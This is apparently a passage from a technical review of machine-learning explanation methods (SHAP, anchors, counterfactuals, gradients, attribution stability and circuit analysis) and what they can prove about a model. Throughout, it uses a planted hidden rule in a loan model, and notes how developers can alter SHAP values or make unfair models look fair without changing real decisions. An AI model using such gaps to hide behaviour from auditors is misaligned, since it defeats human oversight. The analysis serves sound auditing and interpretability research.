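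With unlimited depth, a tree can do this for any finite sample (Theorem 6.2). It puts a tiny box with the desired output around each sampled applicant and corrects the average somewhere else. When there are several features, the SHAP values also depend on the outputs for invented applicants who share at least one exact value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random applicant has zero probability of sharing an exact value with $x_0$, so the tree can leave those outputs unchanged. At a fixed depth $K$, the tree has at most $2^K$ leaves, and a large enough sample can use them all, leaving none to correct the average.

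The theorem extends to additive models whose component functions are deep trees, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. Knowing the exact contribution of a feature such as income at one value doesn't constrain its contribution at nearby values, so anyone reading a SHAP dependence plot has to assume that the contribution doesn't change sharply between the plotted points.

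Even where SHAP is informative, the information can be hard to use. Proposition 6.1 concerns functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. There the proof finds an excluded pattern by sampling every cell except the applicant's own and checking the average. With ten features at ten levels each, that takes almost ten billion cells. The proposition also includes a case where SHAP fails on a grid. If two features are always equal in the data, SHAP depends on invented applicants for whom they differ, and a developer can change the outputs for these people, and so the SHAP values, without affecting any real decision. (The example assumes that everyone already knows the average output.)

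### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes explaining a decision by a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. For example, a model of loan defaults predicted a bad loan for one applicant, and the rule was a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less. The rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same prediction as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The method searches for a rule with high coverage and a precision of at least 95%, estimating precision by running the model on random samples.

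By Theorem 7.1, any anchor with a precision $p$ below 1 is uninformative on trees of unlimited depth, even though an anchor, unlike a gradient, describes a whole region. The exceptions have a total probability of $1 - p$ within the rule, but they can be anywhere in the region. Given 10,000 sampled applicants who satisfy the rule, a tree can put a box around each and reverse the decision for all of them. If the boxes are small enough, their total probability is less than $1 - p$, and the tree can include exceptions elsewhere to make the precision exactly $p$.

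An anchor with precision 1 excludes every pattern in which someone who satisfies the rule gets a different decision. Sampling can't establish that the precision is 1, because a thousand samples without an exception are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with exceptions in 0.3% of cases.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works. To find it, Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms,

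$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x_0, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance, and they raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search can get stuck at a point that is not the nearest, so they restart it from several random places and keep the best result.

Günther and colleagues treat the result of such a search as any point that gets a different decision. The explanation then adds only one more prediction, which a class that can fit any finite set of points can also fit (Theorem 8.1). For trees of limited depth, fitting the extra point can take one more leaf than the tree has, so the explanation can rule something out. It can also do so when the model's slope is bounded, although a bounded slope was not enough for gradients. For example, if a point scores 2 above the cutoff and the score changes by at most 10 per unit, every point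 within 0.2 units gets the same decision.

A true nearest counterfactual is informative without any such limit. Suppose income is the only feature and the bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000. If £45,000 is the nearest income with a different decision, the bank would refuse every applicant who earns more than £15,000 and less than £45,000. With several features, the nearest point reachable by changing only one is not enough, because a random applicant almost never differs from $x_0$ in just one feature.

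One of Wachter and colleagues' inferences needs this stronger guarantee. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For a Black student with an exam score of 28, the search proposed a score of 33.5 and a change of race to white. They take such a result as evidence that the prediction depends on race. This follows if the counterfactual is truly the nearest, because if race had no effect, leaving it alone would give the same prediction with a smaller change. But the two predictions alone are compatible with a network that uses only the exam score. Running the network again with the new score and the original race would show whether the change of race affected the prediction. As they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, even if it is the nearest.

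### Collecting more explanations

Theorem 10.1 shows that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so an auditor cannot make up for weak explanations by collecting more of them. For gradients, the proof uses a separate small ball around each explained input. For SHAP, the applicants who share an exact value with any of the finitely many explained applicants still have probability zero.

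The predictions at the explained inputs restrict the class, but the explanations don't restrict it any further. With the rippled lines, even a million gradients don't narrow down the slope of the underlying line, while the score at $t = 2$ fixes it to within 0.2 points.

Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 3 units. According to one anchor, the model approves 90% of applicants between 0 and 2. According to another, it approves 14 out of 15 between 0 and 3. Both imply refusals over a total width of 0.2 units, so all the refusals lie below 2, and the model approves essentially everyone between 2 and 3. Although each anchor allows exceptions, together they certify a whole region, as a perfect anchor or a nearest counterfactual does, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's original title.

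### Certain and probable conclusions

The result on anchors shows how strict the definition is. If we draw 100 new applicants who satisfy a rule with 95% precision, the chance that all 100 are exceptions is $0.05^{100}$, or about $10^{-130}$, for any fixed model. But the definition lets the alternative model depend on the sample, so some model always has these particular 100 as exceptions, and the anchor counts as uninformative, even at 99.99% precision.

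People can nevertheless use such rules to predict a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's output on new cases, and to answer only when very confident. On census income data, the students' answers were right 55% of the time without explanations, 68% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. With the anchor, they answered in 43% of cases instead of 80%, because they could see where the rule didn't apply. But after a second anchor, the share of correct answers on the same data fell to 87%, and on re-arrest data one LIME explanation worked as well as one anchor.

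In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation by the expected improvement it makes possible in a specified decision, which gives credit for conclusions that are only probable. Suppose a model approves 60% of all applicants and someone must guess its decisions. Always guessing "approved" is right 60% of the time, but for applicants who satisfy a 95% anchor for approval, the same guess is right 95% of the time. A gradient comes with no stated error rate, so a similar calculation for it would require assumptions about which models are likely. According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), work on explanations that hold only with high probability has become prominent partly because explanations that guarantee a prediction can be too long for people to understand.

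The right standard depends on the claim. A counterfactual that is uninformative about other people still gives the applicant one income at which she would get the loan, which may be all she needs. For claims about hidden behaviour, certainty is closer to the right standard. The planted rule about savings ending in 4417 would affect roughly one applicant in 10,000, and an anchor with 95% precision allows 500 times as many exceptions.

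Günther and colleagues describe their notion of information as purely mathematical and non-constructive, so a proof that an explanation is informative doesn't identify the information or show how to extract it. They regard this as an advantage for the negative results, which hold whatever the reader hoped to learn. They present their theorems as a first version of a broader conjecture that only simple functions have useful explanations at every input.

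The theory also covers only tabular data and usually assumes that the features are continuous. Several proofs rely on continuous features when they change a model in a tiny region that the sample almost surely misses. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a random draw can hit the exact prompt being explained, and these proofs do not carry over to language models without modification.

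## Can Shapley values mislead about which features matter?

Many people use SHAP to rank features, which is more modest than using it to predict a model's output on other inputs. They assume that the features with the largest absolute SHAP values mattered most for the decision. Shapley values are the only way to divide credit that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms, and people usually cite this to justify the ranking. But the axioms apply only after someone has decided what the model would output with some of its features missing. Depending on that decision, a feature that determines the output can get a value of zero.

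### The axioms and what they leave open

A game assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of features, including the empty set. Lloyd Shapley introduced his axioms in 1953 for players who share winnings. In their usual form, applied to features, they require the following:

- The values add up to $v$ of all the features minus $v(\varnothing)$. This is the sum property.
- Two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
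- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

Together these conditions leave no freedom. Any game is a constant plus a sum of simple games, one for each non-empty set $T$, in which a set of features earns $c_T$ if it contains all of $T$ and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, the features outside $T$ add nothing and get zero. The features in $T$ are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of $c_T$. Adding up the simple games gives

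$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{c_T}{|T|},$$

which is the earlier SHAP formula in another form.

Nothing in this argument determines $v$. The interventional and conditional versions of SHAP, for instance, differ only in their choice of $v$, which for the conditional version is

$$v(S, x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) for the half of applicants with an annual income above the median, and 0 for the rest. The applicants' data also includes monthly salary, which is always a twelfth of annual income, but the model doesn't use it. For an approved applicant, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to annual income and 0 to monthly salary. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because learning either number reveals the decision. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms. Someone who wants to know which features the model uses will prefer the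 interventional attribution.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, credit earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Sundararajan and Najmi, with observing that different games produce different scores. According to Günther and colleagues, Kumar and co-authors gave examples in 2020 where intricate dependencies between features cause Shapley values to misrepresent what the features contribute. In the next few examples, however, the features are all independent, so the two versions of SHAP give the same scores and switching between them does not avoid the problem.

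### Sufficient reasons

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge SHAP's rankings against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the output at an input $a$ if fixing those features guarantees the output, whatever values the others take:

$$x_S = a_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(a) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

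A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose change could alter the output.

One of their examples can be read as a loan policy. The bank approves applicants with a job if they have savings, and applicants without a job if they have a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has a job and a guarantor but no savings. Her job and her lack of savings form the only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, so the guarantor is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of job, savings and guarantor are equally common, SHAP gives −3/8 to savings, −1/4 to the job and 1/8 to the guarantor.

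In that case the irrelevant feature at least comes last. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of smaller examples in which it comes first. One member has two binary features and four equally common inputs:

$$f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1, \qquad f(0,1) = 0, \qquad f(0,0) = 4.$$

At the input $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1. So $x_1$ alone is the only minimal sufficient reason, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The game has four values:

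| Features fixed at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

There are two orders in which to fix the features, and averaging over them gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 1.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.5 - 1.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = -0.5.$$

The feature that determines the output, $x_1$, gets zero, and the irrelevant feature gets the entire difference from the average. $x_1$ would get −1 if the only baseline were $(0,0)$ and 1 if it were $(0,1)$. The two baselines with $x_1 = 1$ contribute nothing to its value. SHAP averages over all four baselines, so the −1 and 1 cancel.

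In the general version of the example, the outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, and the SHAP values are 0 and $\alpha$, so the misleading value can be arbitrarily large. Létoffé and his co-authors also construct continuous models with a bounded slope that have the same four averages, and argue that models differentiable any number of times can have them too. A model's smoothness is therefore not enough reason to trust the ranking.

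### How common the wrong rankings are

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of these functions, Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, they rank an irrelevant feature first for at least one input. One such function outputs 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At $(0,0,0,0)$ it outputs 0, and changing $x_1$ alone would not change that. Yet SHAP gives 0.17 to $x_1$ and −0.12 to each of the others.

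These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because each function has sixteen inputs and is counted if even one of them shows the problem. By the paper's totals, an irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 of about a million predictions, or 0.16%, and outranks some relevant feature in at most 10%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above a small minimum, but that is little evidence of how common they are. Training also doesn't pick Boolean functions uniformly at random, so none of these figures is an error rate for real models.

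### A defence of SHAP

One can defend the value of −0.5 in the two-feature example as the right answer to a question about averages. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is either 0 or 4, depending on $x_2$. Someone who knows nothing about the input and then learns that $x_2 = 1$ should lower their estimate of the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Over all four inputs, $x_2$ is the more important feature, because the best prediction of the output without it has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1.25 without $x_1$.

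SHAP doesn't violate its axioms here. The axioms require a value of zero for a feature that adds nothing, but they don't imply that a feature with a value of zero adds nothing. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the stronger claim that the axioms ensure that any effect of a feature will be reflected in its contribution. The example refutes that claim because the effects of $x_1$, −0.5 and 0.5, cancel.

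Whether the SHAP ranking is correct therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Someone at $(1,1)$ who wants a different output has to change $x_1$, so a ranking that puts $x_2$ first is wrong for her purposes. The same ranking is correct for an analyst who wants to know how this person's features move the expected output away from the population average. The counterexamples show that a SHAP ranking can't be treated as a list of the features that determined one particular output, though many people read it that way.

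### Corrected scores and their price

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the game so that a set of features has the value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. Shapley and Martin Shubik used this kind of game in 1954 to measure voting power, with 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. In the two-feature example, the four values of the game become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

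The corrected scores are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They always add up to 1 rather than to the output minus the average. They also do not depend on the size of any change, so they would be the same if $f(0,0)$ were 4,000 instead of 4.

Suppose a model approves the 60% of applicants with a high income, plus anyone whose savings end in 4417 (the planted rule), and suppose income and savings are independent. A refusal is guaranteed only when both income and savings are fixed, so for a refused applicant each gets a corrected score of 0.5. Ordinary SHAP gives about −0.6 to income and −0.00007 to savings. The corrected score shows that savings can change the decision, which most readers would overlook if they saw only the SHAP value. But it treats savings as equal to income, although the planted rule affects one applicant in 10,000.

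Exact corrected scores can also be much harder to compute than SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues therefore tried a substitute that takes less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output being explained and 0 if it doesn't, then runs SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the substitute never did. But the substitute isn't guaranteed to avoid such rankings. For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, the replacement changes at most the signs of the scores, so the four-feature function above still gets a misleading ranking.

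*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) estimates the corrected scores by checking sufficiency on a sample of inputs. On ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, the resulting rankings had essentially no correlation with those of the SHAP software. This confirms that the two kinds of score measure different things, but it doesn't show which is more useful. Sampling also loses the guarantee that motivated the correction. A set of features passes the check unless a sampled input matches it and has a different output, so a set can pass because no sampled input matches it.

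### Dropping features with small average values

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can affect the model's output even when its average is exactly zero. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output clearly depends on both coordinates, but the interventional SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring.

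This is possible because interventional SHAP combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The model's outputs there don't affect any real prediction, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could use a linear program to choose them so that everything cancels. They note that other researchers used the same freedom in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

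Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each feature but makes the features independent, so the odd combinations become part of the data over which one averages. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use feature $j$ and satisfies

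$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le d^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ also follows the shuffled distribution.

The decomposition into simple games gives a short proof. When features are independent, $f$ is a sum of pieces $f_T$, one for each set $T$, where $f_T$ depends only on the features in $T$ and averages to zero over each of them. At an input $x$, the number $f_T(x)$ plays the role of $c_T$, so $\phi_j(x)$ is the sum of $f_T(x)/|T|$ over the sets that contain $j$. Let $g$ be the sum of the pieces that don't involve $j$, which is simply $f$ averaged over feature $j$. Different pieces are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up:

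$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_j^2] = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_T^2]}{|T|^2} \ge \frac{1}{d^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f - g)^2\big].$$

Since $|\phi_j|$ is at most 1, the left-hand side is at most $\mathbb{E}|\phi_j|$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The pieces can cancel at one input, as they did at $(1,1)$, but not at every input. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ has SHAP values of −1 at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(0,0)$.

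Bhattacharjee and colleagues use more complicated algebra, which lets them prove the same bound for KernelSHAP as well, with an added term for sampling error. The bound holds even when KernelSHAP approximates the exact SHAP values poorly, so anyone who already uses the software can get the guarantee by shuffling the columns first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend this as a first choice for selecting features, because better methods exist.

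To guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01, the bound requires an average SHAP value below 0.0001 with ten features and below 0.000001 with a hundred. The guarantee also applies to shuffled applicants, and the error on real ones may be larger. If one feature determines another, as annual income determines monthly salary, real applicants may be a tiny share of the shuffled population, and we can learn almost nothing about them from an average over that population.

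Even where the bound is tight enough, a small average error does not rule out rare behaviour. In the loan model with the planted rule, savings have an average absolute SHAP value of about 0.00008. Dropping savings would change the decision for only 0.004% of applicants, but these are exactly the people the planted rule approves.

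## Can an attribution be both faithful and stable?

An attribution can be correct for one applicant and one model but still cause problems when compared with others. Two applicants with almost identical finances may receive opposite advice, or the bank may retrain its model on the same data and then give a different main reason for the same refusal. Many researchers therefore want attributions to be stable, meaning that they change only a little when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. Both kinds of stability can conflict with faithfulness to the model, for unrelated reasons.

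### Small changes of the input

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider a person who can move her input $x$ by at most a distance $\delta$ and wants to reach some input $y$ with a good enough outcome. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards such a $y$ whenever one is within reach:

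$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0.$$

This requirement is lenient because the attribution can have any length and point to any suitable $y$, and it can be anything if no suitable $y$ is within reach. A method is robust if $\phi$ is continuous in $x$, with no jumps. The theorem is that for any reasonable measure of a good outcome that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

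Their running example comes from van Erven's struggle to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program rejects photographs with too little contrast, measured as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the program accepts a photograph if $x^2 \ge 4$, and users can change $x$ by up to 3. At $x = 1.5$, a user can succeed only by increasing $x$, since decreasing it by 3 gives −1.5, which is still rejected. At $x = -1.5$, a user can succeed only by decreasing it. So the attribution must be positive at 1.5 and negative at −1.5, and if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every user in between can succeed by changing $x$, and an attribution of zero doesn't show which way to change it.

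Fokkema and colleagues also ran standard methods on pictures of this kind. For one rejected picture, in which the person and background were equally bright, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel the same value. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly would not increase the contrast between the person and the background.

Most of the theorems discussed so far rely on two models that the reader cannot tell apart, so knowing more about the model helps. Here, every method fails on a single model, and even complete knowledge of that model would not help, because the explanation format allows only one direction per input.

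Every method must therefore give up one of the two properties on some models. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous, so they sometimes fail to provide recourse, while the nearest counterfactual always provides recourse, so it sometimes jumps. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, which seems right because a jump isn't an error. Users at $x = 0.01$ and $x = -0.01$ may get opposite advice, and both will succeed if they follow it. They can still complain that the bank or the railway treats similar people differently.

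The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The direction to the nearest accepted input is then both recourse sensitive and continuous. For example, the accepted inputs form a convex set if a bank requires at least one unit of income *and* one unit of savings.

Replacing "and" with "or" can bring the conflict back. Suppose applicants can raise either income or savings by up to 0.6 units, but not both. Someone with an income of 0.9 and no savings has to raise her income, and someone with savings of 0.9 and no income has to raise his savings. Gradual changes in income and savings can lead from the first applicant to the second, for instance through someone with 0.9 of each, so that everyone along the way has at least one workable option. Somewhere on this path the advice must switch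 abruptly from income to savings, because no one can raise both. Fokkema and colleagues characterise exactly which models have this problem for people who can change only one feature.

They suggest reporting the set of all directions that work. In the photograph example, users below −1 are told to decrease $x$, users above 1 to increase it, and users in between that they can do either. The set still changes suddenly at −1 and 1, where an option appears or disappears, so robustness has to mean a weaker kind of continuity. But neighbouring users always have an option in common. The suggestion is only a sketch, and with many features the set of workable directions could be hard to compute or to describe. (Other methods certify that one explanation stays the same within a stated distance of the input.)

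### Inputs that the model treats alike

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the inputs into regions and computes $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ in each, with different $w$ and $b$. Since the model applies the same rule throughout a region, one might want every input there to get the same attribution. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this property weak dependence on the input. The gradient has this property because it equals $w$ throughout each region.

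No method with the sum property can have it in general. The output varies within a region, so the total of the attributions has to vary too. In one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples, the model computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
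| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The model is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three inputs, yet their attribution ranking reverses. The attributions correctly divide the total because they include the slopes along the path from the baseline to each input.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove the conflict for a requirement broader than the sum property, which they call completeness: a reader must be able to recover the output from the input and the attributions. To do this throughout a region, the attributions would have to encode all $D$ weights and the constant $b$, and $D$ numbers are too few for $D + 1$ parameters. (The count presupposes that the encoding is continuous. Otherwise one could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.)

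Their remedy is to use more numbers. For a ReLU network with constants $b$ in its units,

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f^\top x + \nabla_b f^\top b,$$

so one can give a share of the output to each constant as well as to each feature. In the loan model, the debt term can be written as $-5 + 5\max(0, 1 - x_3)$. For the applicant with two units of debt, this "full gradient" gives 0 to debt and −5 to the first constant. It thus agrees with the gradient that a small repayment changes nothing, and it still accounts for the 5 points. But the applicant will make little of points that belong to a constant. The division also depends on how the network is built: if it computes the same term as $-5x_3 + 5\max(0, x_3 - 1)$, the −5 goes to the constant inside the maximum instead.

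### Retraining the model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of features can survive retraining. They mostly rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They would like a ranking to be

- faithful: it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$;
- stable: it is the same for every model $f$ in the class;
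- full: it puts one of any two features above the other, without ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different models that are almost equally good. The property requires that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the class contains a model $f$ with $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$ and a model $f'$ with $\phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$.

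Suppose a ranking is full, stable and faithful. Because it is full, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But $k$ is more important than $j$ in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked this proof, along with the rest of a theory of 305 theorems and lemmas, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an early version of their axioms, but a proof checker doesn't test whether axioms are true of real models. The paper uses further axioms about how boosted decision trees choose their splits to derive that, when two features have correlation $\rho$, the trees use the favoured one $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as the other. This ratio is 5.26 at a correlation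 of 0.9, but the measured ratio in trained trees of various depths was between 1.3 and 2.5.

### Whether training produces such pairs of models

The ranking theorem follows almost directly from its premise, since no single order of two features can agree with two models that order them differently. An appendix to the paper makes much the same point when it compares the theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting, which it describes as much deeper. So the useful question is when training produces models that disagree.

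Caraker and colleagues give a general argument for symmetric features. Suppose income and savings are interchangeable in the data, meaning that swapping the two columns leaves the distribution of applicants and outcomes unchanged. Any model that relies more on income then has a counterpart that takes savings in place of income and income in place of savings. The counterpart relies more on savings and has exactly the same average error. If the features are only roughly interchangeable, the counterpart is slightly worse.

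Correlation plays no part in this argument, but it matters because correlated features can stand in for each other, so training may favour either one even when their true effects differ. In one set of simulations, two features whose true effects differed by 0.2 never swapped ranks at a correlation of 0.5, but did so about half the time at 0.95. The paper's figures are inconsistent about where the change occurs. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

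Both outcomes occur in real data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset that describes cell nuclei in tissue samples. The perimeter and area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped in 48% of comparisons. In data on 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club, the applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but no correlated pair was unstable, because age was about three times as important as credit history length. Instability also requires some source of randomness. When the software used all the data for every tree, 50 different random seeds produced 50 identical models.

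A survey of how common instability is covered 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked one way by some models and the other way by at least three of the 20. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features, anywhere in the ranking, passed its test for reversals. Caraker and colleagues also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But requiring only one pair pushes the figure up. By their own calculation, a pair whose order is reversed in only 5% of models still passes the test 7.5% of the time. A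 dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of being counted as unstable if the pairs were independent. The survey does establish that correlated features often change places somewhere in the ranking.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants got a different main reason for the refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

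### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models independently and average each feature's importance over them. Averaging over $M$ runs reduces the variance of a feature's importance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/M$. Two features are reported as tied when the difference between their averages is too small to trust, which gives up the full ranking. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, finds that retraining with different seeds gives most of the benefit when the underlying relationship is linear, so the method of combining the models matters little in that case.

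Exact ties occur only in an idealised, perfectly balanced collection of models. In practice, Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test: they treat two features as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. Anyone who ranks by the averages alone can still get unstable results. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the order still flipped in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The reported rate falls to zero at 50, but they had trained only 50 models, and there is only one way to average all of them. Their formula for keeping flips below 5%,

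$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma_{jk}^2}{\Delta_{jk}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{jk}$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma_{jk}$ the standard deviation of the difference between runs, calls for about 120 models for this pair. For a large language model, even 25 training runs would be out of the question.

The average also describes the training procedure rather than any one model. Suppose the bank's deployed model contains the planted rule about savings, and 24 retrained models don't. Averaging the attributions over all 25 models would shrink any trace of the rule to a twenty-fifth of its size. Someone investigating the deployed model needs that model's own attributions, however much they would change with retraining.

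The ranking theorem is therefore no obstacle to a safety argument about one fixed set of weights. A full ranking can be faithful to those weights, and two auditors who apply the same deterministic method to the same weights and data will get the same result. Caraker and colleagues say that a SHAP-based audit for hidden discrimination can be a coin flip, but this applies to auditors who examine different training runs. They acknowledge that a fixed model's ranking is reproducible.

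The theorem does matter if a developer wants to carry an argument over to the next version of a model. The old ranking may be wrong for the new weights even if the new model performs equally well. The developer can easily recompute attributions, but redoing the analysis takes more effort when the evidence includes months of human work on one network's internals. The paper's only evidence about language models is preliminary. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model, five times on the same sentiment task and ranked words by how much attention they received. For 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, the order was not the same in all five runs. These runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they are weak evidence of how much would change if a developer trained a new model from scratch.

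## Do circuits and causal abstractions identify the algorithm a network runs?

Many incompatible accounts of a single network's mechanism can pass the tests that researchers use, even though researchers can read and change every number inside the network. A ranking of the network's features, by contrast, can be both faithful and reproducible once the weights are fixed.

An explanation of this kind names an algorithm and specifies which parts of the network carry it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of finding one. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs on its own, then work out what its components compute. Or they can start from an algorithm that solves the task and search the activations for places that might hold its variables. The paper tests whether either approach yields an identifiable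 explanation, meaning the only one that meets the criteria in use.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers who start from an algorithm test it with interchange interventions. Consider the sums 27 + 64 = 91 and 18 + 11 = 29. The method taught in schools uses a carry, which is 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second. If we work through 27 + 64 but replace the carry with its value from 18 + 11, we get 81. So if a language model stores the carry in some part of its activations, copying that part from its run on the second sum into its run on the first should make it answer 81.

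Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network $f$ and the algorithm $A$ give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(b_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i)\big) = A\big(b_i;\, c \leftarrow c(s_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $b_i$ is the base input, $s_i$ is the source input that supplies the new value, and $h$ is the part of the activations that supposedly stores the algorithm's variable $c$.

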